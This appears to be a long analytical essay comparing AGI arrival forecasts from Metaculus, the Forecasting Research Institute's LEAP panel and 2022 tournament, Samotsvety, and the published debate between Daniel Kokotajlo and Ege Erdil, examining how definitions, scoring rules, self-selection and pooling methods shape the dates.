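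One problem with this guess is that better coding agents do little to help a robot build a model car, unless forecasters also expect AI to speed up robotics research. Another is that the median for weakly general AI, which involves no robots, hardly moved, going from October to September 2027. It had already been in 2027 for some time. The median on Metaculus was October 2027 when 1,523 people had forecast, and May 2027 in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), with 1,663 forecasters. So between October 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's expected gap between the two milestones shrank from more than five and a half years to just over three.

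One explanation is that many people are forecasting their own idea of AGI rather than the four conditions. In March 2026, the influences on the date with the most user votes were a Chinese war with Taiwan (84) and strong American regulation of AI companies (52). Both would affect AI as a whole much more than they would affect robots that build scale models.

The shape of the curve also changed, mostly because the crowd gave less probability to late dates. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the date by which it gave AGI a 25% chance moved less than seven months earlier, while the 75% date moved nearly nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036. In October 2025 a quarter of the crowd's probability lay after mid-2045, when the late camp expects AGI, and by July 2026 much less than a quarter did. This could mean that sceptics changed their minds, or just that fewer of them had forecast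 recently.

The July figure also predates a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Many people reconsidered their forecast dates after that report, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### Can a volunteer crowd forecast AGI?

80,000 Hours thinks that the people who answer Metaculus' AGI question are unusually interested in AI, which is hard to dispute, since they chose to answer it. Unlike AI Impacts, Metaculus has no list of invited people against which to check for bias. People who follow AI closely may know more about it, but they may also have become interested because they expected it to matter soon.

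People who defend the crowd's forecast usually cite its record. Peter Mühlbacher and two colleagues at Metaculus scored the community's forecasts on AI questions that had already resolved. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community had a Brier score of 0.207. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The crowd did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities, where its error score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for treating every outcome in the range as equally likely.

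These results are evidence against critics' claim that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to chance. But the crowd did better across all subjects, with a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The Metaculus team suspects that AI questions are harder, which seems plausible. It also concedes that a good record across many AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The AGI forecast's long range is a bigger problem. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, only eight questions on any subject had lasted long enough for anyone to score the crowd's forecasts from five years before the outcome, and there is no comparable record for judging a forecast made in 2020 about 2070.

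Critics also worry about stale predictions from people who entered a date years ago and never came back. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of a question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster confirms it or has changed the setting. This hardly helps on this question, because in 2025 its closing date was December 2199, and 10% of its lifetime was nearly 18 years. Even if it closed at the end of 2079, where the chart ended in March 2026, a forecast could stand for about six years. The recency weights work much better, because with 1,900 active forecasts the oldest few hundred count for almost nothing. But the weights depend on the order of forecasts, not their age, so when few people are forecasting, a forecast from months ago can still count heavily. The weights also make the median less stable, because a few dozen new forecasts can move it.

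The scoring incentives are also weak. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period until the scheduled closing date, and counts every day after an early resolution as zero. This stops people from gaming questions that can only resolve early in one direction. But if general AI arrives in November 2030, a question due to close in 2199 will have run for less than 6% of its scheduled life. A forecaster who had earned the best possible Baseline score for a date question, 183, every day since August 2020 would end up with about 10 points. The median score on questions about dates and quantities is 14. With a closing date at the end of 2079, the same forecaster would get about 31. Someone who correctly expects AGI in 2070 would also have to wait until then to receive any points.

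Metaculus' best reply is that its scoring rule is still proper, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by entering a date they don't believe, however small the reward. Weak incentives therefore explain carelessness, such as not reading the conditions, better than they explain a bias towards early or late dates.

80,000 Hours criticizes the conditions as both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because AI could do remote jobs or help with scientific research without being able to assemble a model kit. They are too lenient because none of them involves long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a prediction market with very few traders, gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the main question won't deserve to be called AGI.

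The question's conditions are public and mostly concrete, so people will eventually be able to tell whether the forecast was right. That is much harder with a survey about machines that could do "every task". Forecasters on the site also seem to expect AGI to replace many workers, despite what the conditions leave out. Twenty-eight of them forecast what share of the American population will have a job five years after AGI, and their median was about 40%, compared with roughly 60% today.

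## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: a 2050 median

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and intends to run it for at least three years. It chooses people whom a government might consult about AI, whereas Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up. The panel receives a new set of questions about once a month. The 2050 median comes from Wave 8 of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

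### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one survey over the first three waves: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute puts the same questions to 1,400 members of the American public and to 60 superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

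Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, compared with the roughly $50 that AI Impacts pays. They can also win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons, though an accuracy prize is a weak incentive on a question that may take decades to resolve. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters.

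The AI Impacts date may move partly because different people reply to each survey. Sarma and colleagues think that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from this noise. This works only if people stay on the panel. 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, but only 4% fewer completed the third than the second.

The panel also has a problem with self-selection. Of 4,013 people listed as eligible in the four fields, 280 (about 7%) took part, though the institute may not have written to everyone listed. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing good in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the people invited. (The institute defined these ties broadly, including anyone who works on AI safety.) Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The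 institute corrects for these differences by giving more weight to under-represented groups, which hardly changed the results in the first three waves. But it can correct only for traits it has measured, such as age, employer and experience. An economist who finds AGI exciting may be more likely to join than one who finds it silly, and weighting by profession wouldn't correct for that.

If forecasters do form two camps, they don't seem to divide by profession. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups of experts in pairs on every question with a clear direction of AI progress, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small enough that the comparisons could miss modest differences, but the results give little support to the common view that economists are more sceptical about AI progress than AI company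 staff.

### The Wave 8 forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The comparison is with professionals in 2025.

The word "every" makes this definition hard to meet. A system that outdid excellent lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fall short if it couldn't match excellent air traffic controllers. It doesn't need a robot body, though, so the model Ferrari task that may be making the Metaculus date later doesn't apply. A footnote to the institute's results describes AGI a little differently, as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition sets a higher standard of human performance, but it perhaps covers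 a looser range of work, and it leaves out the cost.

Experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a middle half from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047. This reverses the usual pattern of the first three waves, in which superforecasters mostly expected less progress than experts where the two groups differed.

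Each expert gave a 25% year, a 50% year and a 75% year, and the published figures of 2039, 2050 and 2065 are the median answers to each. The range from 2039 to 2065 therefore describes how unsure a typical expert is. It doesn't show how much the experts disagree, or mean that a quarter of them named a year before 2039. The experts' own medians could be bunched around 2050 or split between 2035 and 2070, and the three published figures could be the same.

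The same wave also asked about a much narrower milestone. METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Experts therefore expect AI to handle a full day's programming fairly reliably about twenty years before it can do every desk job, and the gap for superforecasters is almost as long. People who extrapolate from the METR trend to AGI around 2030 assume this gap will be short.

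### From 2050 to about 2057

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. Including the 20% chance that it arrives later or never moves the median to the later 2050s. The median over all outcomes is the 62.5% point of the conditional curve (50% divided by 80%), halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065. A straight line between those points puts the median in the middle of 2057, while a curve that rises more slowly as time passes would put it a year or so earlier. If the superforecasters' curve is about as wide, the same adjustment moves their median from 2047 to about 2054.

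The size of the correction depends heavily on how likely a forecaster thinks AGI is to arrive at all. With the same conditional curve, someone who gave AGI a 95% chance before 2100 would have a median of 2051 or 2052, while someone who gave it a two-thirds chance would have a median of 2065. Headlines that give only the 2050 date leave out this difference.

An imaginary panel of three experts shows how far off a figure built from group medians, like 2057, could be:

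| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Median over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 99% | 2035 | about 2035 |
| Expert B | 80% | 2050 | about 2057 |
| Expert C | 40% | 2070 | none before 2100 |

The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in Wave 8, and the middle expert's date over all outcomes is 2057. If A and B swapped years, so that A said 2050 and B said 2035, the group medians would not change, but the middle date over all outcomes would fall to about 2050, because B's date would move to around 2040. The arrangement in the table is probably closer to the truth, since people who doubt that AGI will ever come are likely to put it late if it does, but checking this would require the individual answers.

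On this estimate the panel's typical expert is well inside the late camp, some 27 years after the Metaculus crowd.

### Asking what the panel will say

In Wave 8, the institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year when that will happen. This is different from asking when AGI will exist. The institute likes such questions because it can settle them with a later survey and then score the forecasts. A similar question in Wave 1 had already caused it problems.

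That question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and AI can write prize-worthy novels and finish years of research in days, weeks or months. The panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

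The institute's November 2025 report presented the first figure as a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. It used this to show how far its experts' views were from those of AI company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Yarrow Bouchard objected that month in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard pointed out that forecasting 55% of the vote for a candidate doesn't mean giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

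Another forum writer worked through the numbers: titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, imagined a panelist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, this panelist expects about 86% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, about 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average vote share to expect is

23% × 86% + 77% × 20% ≈ 35%

The survey scored answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average of the possible results, so the panelist should answer 35%. If the survey had used absolute error, which rewards giving the median, a panelist with the same belief about AI should answer 20%.

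The calculation also works in reverse. On titotal's assumptions, a panelist who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" must think rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. If the panel were certain to be unanimous and correct, the same answer would mean a 23% chance. The published number could therefore reflect quite different beliefs, depending on how much the experts trusted one another's judgement.

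Few panelists are likely to have reasoned this way. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. The report itself described it in the text as a question about the chance of rapid progress, and in a footnote as one about the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". Some panelists probably gave a plain probability and others a vote share, and nobody can now tell which answers were which.

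By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the approach in an exchange with titotal. He argued that even if a stubborn panelist called Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to know what Bob expects his peers to say, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel, and suggested asking for both. That would have added only one question and made the answers much more useful. Karger was more convincing when he said that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, since this was one question out of 18.

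Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, which could have pulled all the answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that the panelists could understand "best matching", and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard put the chance of reaching that scenario by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

Wave 8's wording is better because experts give a probability rather than a share of votes. But their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Suppose an expert thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not AGI exists. An answer of 80% implies that the expert puts the probability of AGI at 87.5%, since 87.5% × 90% + 12.5% × 10% = 80%. By 2100 the panel would have had plenty of time to notice AGI, so the real difference between the answer and the belief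 is probably smaller.

The effect on the date could be larger. Most panelists have to be convinced that AI beats excellent professionals in every desk occupation, and someone has to test it in those occupations first. A few unimpressive results in psychotherapy or diplomacy could delay agreement for years after the system became good enough in nearly every other occupation. The dispute over the slow scenario shows how much informed people can disagree about what AI can do today. An expert who expects AGI in 2047 and allows three years for the panel to agree should answer 2050.

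A panel could also agree too early, perhaps after a run of spectacular results in mathematics and programming, but late agreement seems likelier under such a strict definition. The delay would have to be roughly twenty years to explain why the panel's date is later than the Metaculus one. That is hard to believe, because employers would notice much sooner if they could buy a system that outperformed nine in ten of their professionals.

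### What early and late panelists cite

The reasons panelists wrote for the Wave 1 scenarios in the summer of 2025 explain the disagreement most clearly. The scenarios were about progress by 2030, not AGI dates, but a few panelists gave their AGI forecasts too. One expert, whose median year for AGI was 2030, called the previous three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and expected the next five to bring highly autonomous systems. Another gave a 35% chance that by the end of 2030 AI could automate every task remote workers do, at about the cost of hiring a person. A third wrote that strong AGI would not exist by 2030, because major systems take longer than four or five years to change radically.

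Panelists who disagreed were often looking at the same evidence. The expert with the 2030 median cited METR's results, which suggested that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing four- to tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would be completing tasks that take weeks or months by the late 2020s. A panelist who expected moderate progress made almost the same extrapolation, to tasks of weeks or months by 2030, but concluded that this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world". The two disagreed about how much of human work a system with such abilities could do. Panelists also drew different conclusions from the two and a half years since ChatGPT, which one forecaster thought gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five.

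Those who expected rapid progress also argued that AI would help improve itself, and that companies and governments would spend enough to overcome shortages of chips and power. Those who expected slow progress thought that language models would need a fundamental change of design. They pointed to limited training data, the cost of computing and, above all, energy, and doubted that AI would become reliable enough to work unsupervised. Several brought up self-driving cars, which were still spreading city by city after more than 15 years and $100 billion.

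The panel agreed more about robotics than about any other limitation. One roboticist expected trouble with sensors and communication delays "regardless of how good the brain is". Such problems are a good reason to doubt Wave 1's rapid scenario, in which robots fix the plumbing while doing the dishes, but a poor reason to give a late date in Wave 8, which counts only non-physical tasks. Slow adoption by businesses also matters little to the Wave 8 date, because AGI only has to be on sale. A late date therefore has to rest mainly on objections about design, reliability, data and energy.

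Even panelists with similar forecasts can disagree about the reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes such a disagreement in Wave 4. Some panelists attributed the high value of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If the bubble burst, the first group would presumably forecast AGI later, and the second would be surprised.

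### Nine months of revisions

Wave 8 was also the first to repeat an earlier question. As in Wave 1, the institute asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculated an average from these probabilities.

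| Average expected level in 2040 | Wave 1, summer 2025 | Wave 8, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The expert and superforecaster rows cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so newcomers can't explain the rise. Among these experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved further, with their most common choice shifting from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 to "technology of the century" by Wave 8. Over those nine months, AI progress had also exceeded some of the panel's short-term forecasts, including one for a hard programming benchmark.

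The revision was modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. A larger expected effect by 2040 also does not have to mean an earlier AGI, since AI could become as important as electricity without matching the best professionals in every occupation. In Wave 8, the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35%, but their AGI answers imply only a little over a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2040 that AGI exists.

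## Superforecasters who disagree: the 2022 tournament and Samotsvety

In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts gave AGI dates only three years apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts had given dates 14 years apart. Less than three months after the tournament ended, Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave an earlier date than either group. Samotsvety's date was 2041 and the superforecasters' was 2060, although both had proved themselves on short-term questions, largely about geopolitics.

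### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, because the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers about how the tournament worked.

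Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the institute merged these teams into mixed ones, which argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make further changes. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words.

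Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so it also gave bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The bonuses gave participants a good reason to listen to opponents, though someone could earn one and still be quite wrong about AGI.

### The superforecasters' dates

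Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar reports the AGI results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* One question set nearly the same conditions as Metaculus' question about general AI, but replaced the model Ferrari with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the system didn't need a robot. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120. 80,000 Hours reports that they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, which fits a curve through those points. The experts' median was 2046.

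The tournament's definition left out the robot that Metaculus' required, so 80,000 Hours isn't quite right to describe the two definitions as the same. The omission made the tournament's question easier, yet the superforecasters' date was twenty years later than the Metaculus median, which was 2040 when the tournament closed.

Another question used a human umpire. It asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

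| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Between November 2022 and February 2023 the institute surveyed the participants again, this time without prizes or discussion. It now defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The median forecast among 78 superforecasters was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Drawing a straight line between their answers to the Bostrom question for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. More than twice as many superforecasters answered the survey as the Bostrom question, which may explain part of the difference, but the wording probably explains more.

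Some of them also contradicted themselves. The 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, but only 3% that it would do so before 2100, which can't happen if everyone's answers are consistent. The AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had much the same trouble with differently worded questions.

### Few minds changed

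Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. Forecasts moved most clearly on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts went from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even this movement might have come from the news rather than persuasion.

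Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median years for AGI, a measure of how much they disagreed, fell by 38% during the tournament. Among AI experts it rose by 35%, and their standard deviation on the Bostrom question tripled. Only nine AI experts gave a date and only five answered the Bostrom question, so one or two people could have caused those increases. The superforecasters' growing agreement doesn't make 2060 more likely to be right.

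Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* mostly blamed the format. They argued in comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and by then no longer remembered the details well. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some of the arguments were also poor. Karger recalls experts citing the risk estimates in a book by Toby Ord, and superforecasters answering that these were just one philosopher's opinion.

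A follow-up in April and May 2023 fixed many of these problems without changing the result. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They were asked to find out exactly where they disagreed, and had eight weeks and video calls to do so. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their views on the risk had hardly converged.

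The two groups already agreed that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Many sceptics evidently didn't think that AI able to do nearly all mental work would soon displace humans in this way, so people who give similar dates for AGI can still expect very different futures.

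### Samotsvety in 2022 and 2023

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team in a forecasting competition, then invited others with strong records. A few members are superforecasters. In Samotsvety (2022), eleven members together gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%.

Eight Samotsvety members met again on 21 January 2023. Samotsvety (2023) defines AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. On average, the members gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. 80,000 Hours gives the 2030 figure as 28%, which probably comes from David Atkinson's recalculation for the research group Epoch AI. In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and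 Sempere, 2023), Atkinson explains that he fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers, as AI Impacts does, and pooled the curves using the geometric mean of odds, which gave 28% by 2030 and a median of 2043.

The team's own average for the 50% year was 2041, but six of the eight members gave earlier years, between 2034 and 2039. The other two gave 2050 and 2060, and the median of the eight answers was 2038. So in early 2023 most of this small team held middle dates, and nobody was in the early camp.

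Some recent articles credit Samotsvety with a newer forecast. TechBullion (2026), for example, describes a January 2026 update by eight forecasters and compares it with the 32% from 2022. This update is almost certainly the team's January 2023 post with the wrong year attached. That post also has eight forecasters and makes the same comparison, and its average year is 2041, the same year that secondary reports give for the 2026 update. The error matters because a respected team still giving 2041 in 2026 would be good evidence that middle dates can last.

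At least one Samotsvety founder, Lifland, has kept revising his forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in early 2026 he moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers earlier by more than a year. That milestone is narrower than AGI, and Lifland is only one member of the group.

### Why equally skilled people differed

Differences in definition explain little of the gap. For its 2022 forecast, Samotsvety used a definition from the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, that was almost the same as the one in the tournament's closing survey. The two groups also answered within a few months of each other. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance by 2042, while the superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. Even the most sceptical member of Samotsvety gave 10% by 2042. The groups pooled their answers differently, but no reasonable pooling method would close the gap.

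Yagudin and colleagues told members to follow the spirit of the 2023 definition rather than its letter, so each member was forecasting a slightly different thing. The instruction does avoid a problem with the literal definition, since a commenter on the post pointed out that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy.

A deeper difference was how much weight people gave to history. One tournament team, which Hadshar quotes, thought its members differed mainly in "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". The long view starts from about 75 years of AI research, with many failed predictions and no AGI. A standard way to turn such a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule. It starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely, and after n years without success gives

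chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

With n = 75 in 2022, the rule gives a probability of about 10% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. Some Samotsvety members still gave weight to this kind of reasoning in 2023, but the team had moved towards imagining progress year by year, including a possible slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Its members had also spent time using the latest models.

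The superforecasters weren't simply applying a base rate either. On the Bostrom question they gave much less than Laplace's rule for 2030 and much more for 2100. Their forecasts and Samotsvety's imply these approximate hazard rates:

| Period | Superforecasters, Bostrom question | Samotsvety, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.1% a year | 4.5% a year |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1.1% a year | 3.1% a year |
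| 2050 to 2100 | 2.3% a year | 1.3% a year |

The superforecasters and Samotsvety give similar chances of AGI by 2100, at 75% and 81% respectively. The superforecasters' yearly chance rises over time, as it would if AGI needed breakthroughs that nobody had yet made. Samotsvety's yearly chance starts high and falls, as it would if existing methods were likely either to produce AGI soon or to stop improving. All eight Samotsvety members' own answers imply a lower yearly chance after 2050 than before 2030, although for one of them the difference is tiny, so the fall isn't just a result of averaging optimists with sceptics.

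The superforecasters also doubted the trend in computing power. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing to train AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's inputs gave a 46% chance by 2050. Hadshar and the institute replaced some of those inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts but kept the estimate of how much computing is needed. The chance fell to about 20%, so part of the disagreement was about money and chips.

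A popular explanation for the disagreement, and one Lifland favoured, is that some forecasters have spent more time thinking about AI. In Samotsvety's 2022 post, he trusted his team's forecasts on AI risk more than those of superforecasters in general. He gave little weight to Metaculus because he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done reading equivalent to one long report on the subject, which most of his team had read or skimmed and discussed over several weekly meetings. But in the tournament's 2023 follow-up, the sceptics stayed sceptical even though the median sceptic worked for 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

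Self-selection seems at least as important. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism, and members interested in AI may have been keener to join the exercise. The five who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining still gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years, so the tilt can't explain most of the gap. Three superforecasters at the other extreme told Karger they wouldn't take part in the tournament because they thought the experts were simply wrong.

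The remaining explanation is that the forecasts were made at different times. Samotsvety's 2023 forecast came after ChatGPT's release and the tournament's came before it, but in September 2022 Samotsvety already expected AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did. Such comparisons also become outdated quickly as forecasters revise their views. FutureSearch (2026) found that most of the forecasters it tracked moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

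The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. Superforecasters have since moved their AGI forecasts earlier too. Their 2026 median on LEAP was 2047 if AGI arrives before 2100, or about 2054 over all outcomes, which is six years earlier than the tournament's 2060. The Metaculus median moved eight years, from 2040 when the tournament closed to 2032 in mid-March 2026, shortly before the LEAP survey. But LEAP's definition requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every desk occupation, which is much harder than passing a Turing test and learning an Atari game, so the superforecasters' views have probably shifted by more than six years.

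## Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil: an early and a late forecast compared

Most of the superforecasters and panelists who give AGI dates have explained them only in short comments. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have each published the calculations behind theirs and have argued with each other. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI when they first compared forecasts, and now runs the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil was then at the research group Epoch AI and has since co-founded a company, Mechanize. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was November 2028. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work, as of April 2025, was about 2045, which barely puts him in the late camp.

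### Three curves from 2023

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, of the web forum LessWrong, invited Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, to debate their forecasts in writing for three hours. The main question was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka gives their median waits as 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Each wait is roughly three times the one before, which puts Cotra close to the midpoint between the other two when the waits are compared by ratio. Erdil later recalled the same threefold spacing in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*.

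Despite these gaps, the curves overlapped. Cotra gave about a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's typical scenario or something faster, and 15% to Erdil's or something slower. She found it hard to argue about whether the chance of Kokotajlo's scenario should be 25% or 50%, since one modest piece of evidence could account for the difference.

Erdil's date was so late partly because he was averaging over two very different futures. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models that predict AGI from the growth of computing power. Erdil gave a 50% chance that such a model would turn out to capture most of what mattered, and said that if it did, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Cotra's answers imply roughly an 85% chance of arrival within 40 years, so for Erdil's overall chance to be 50%,

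50% × 85% + 50% × x = 50%

which makes x, his chance of arrival within 40 years if the model is wrong, about 15%. A man with a median of 2063 was therefore giving even odds to a world in which remote work would probably be automatable by the late 2030s. A mixture like this can easily have two peaks, though the curve he drew had one.

Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in the third quarter of 2026, to find out what would change the forecasters' minds. Each forecaster estimated the chance of AGI by 2027, assuming the scenario had come true up to a given stage.

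| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 can operate a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Later in 2024: its developer trains it as a general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Later in 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and it doubles the output of researchers at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
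| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the AI research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Although Erdil was the most sceptical of the three, his forecast jumped from 30% to 95% at the last stage. He explained that he had taken this stage to mean AI could do nearly everything involved in running an AI company. If it could do only the technical research, he would raise his forecast slightly or not at all. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier in large part because he expects an AI that can do AI research to be able to do everything else soon afterwards, while Erdil thinks AI research is about as hard to automate as remote work in general.

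Over dinner, they later agreed on a test, which Kokotajlo described in a comment on *AI Timelines*. He has plenty of ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He thought that within four years AI would probably be able to replace the engineers he would need to run most of them, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within fifteen. Whoever was wrong would move towards the other's position. Kokotajlo looks likely to be right, given how good coding agents had become by early 2026.

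### The early case: from coding to everything else

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, used to estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing computers with the human brain. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.

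The simplest version assumes that the length of these tasks keeps doubling at a steady pace:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required length ÷ current length)

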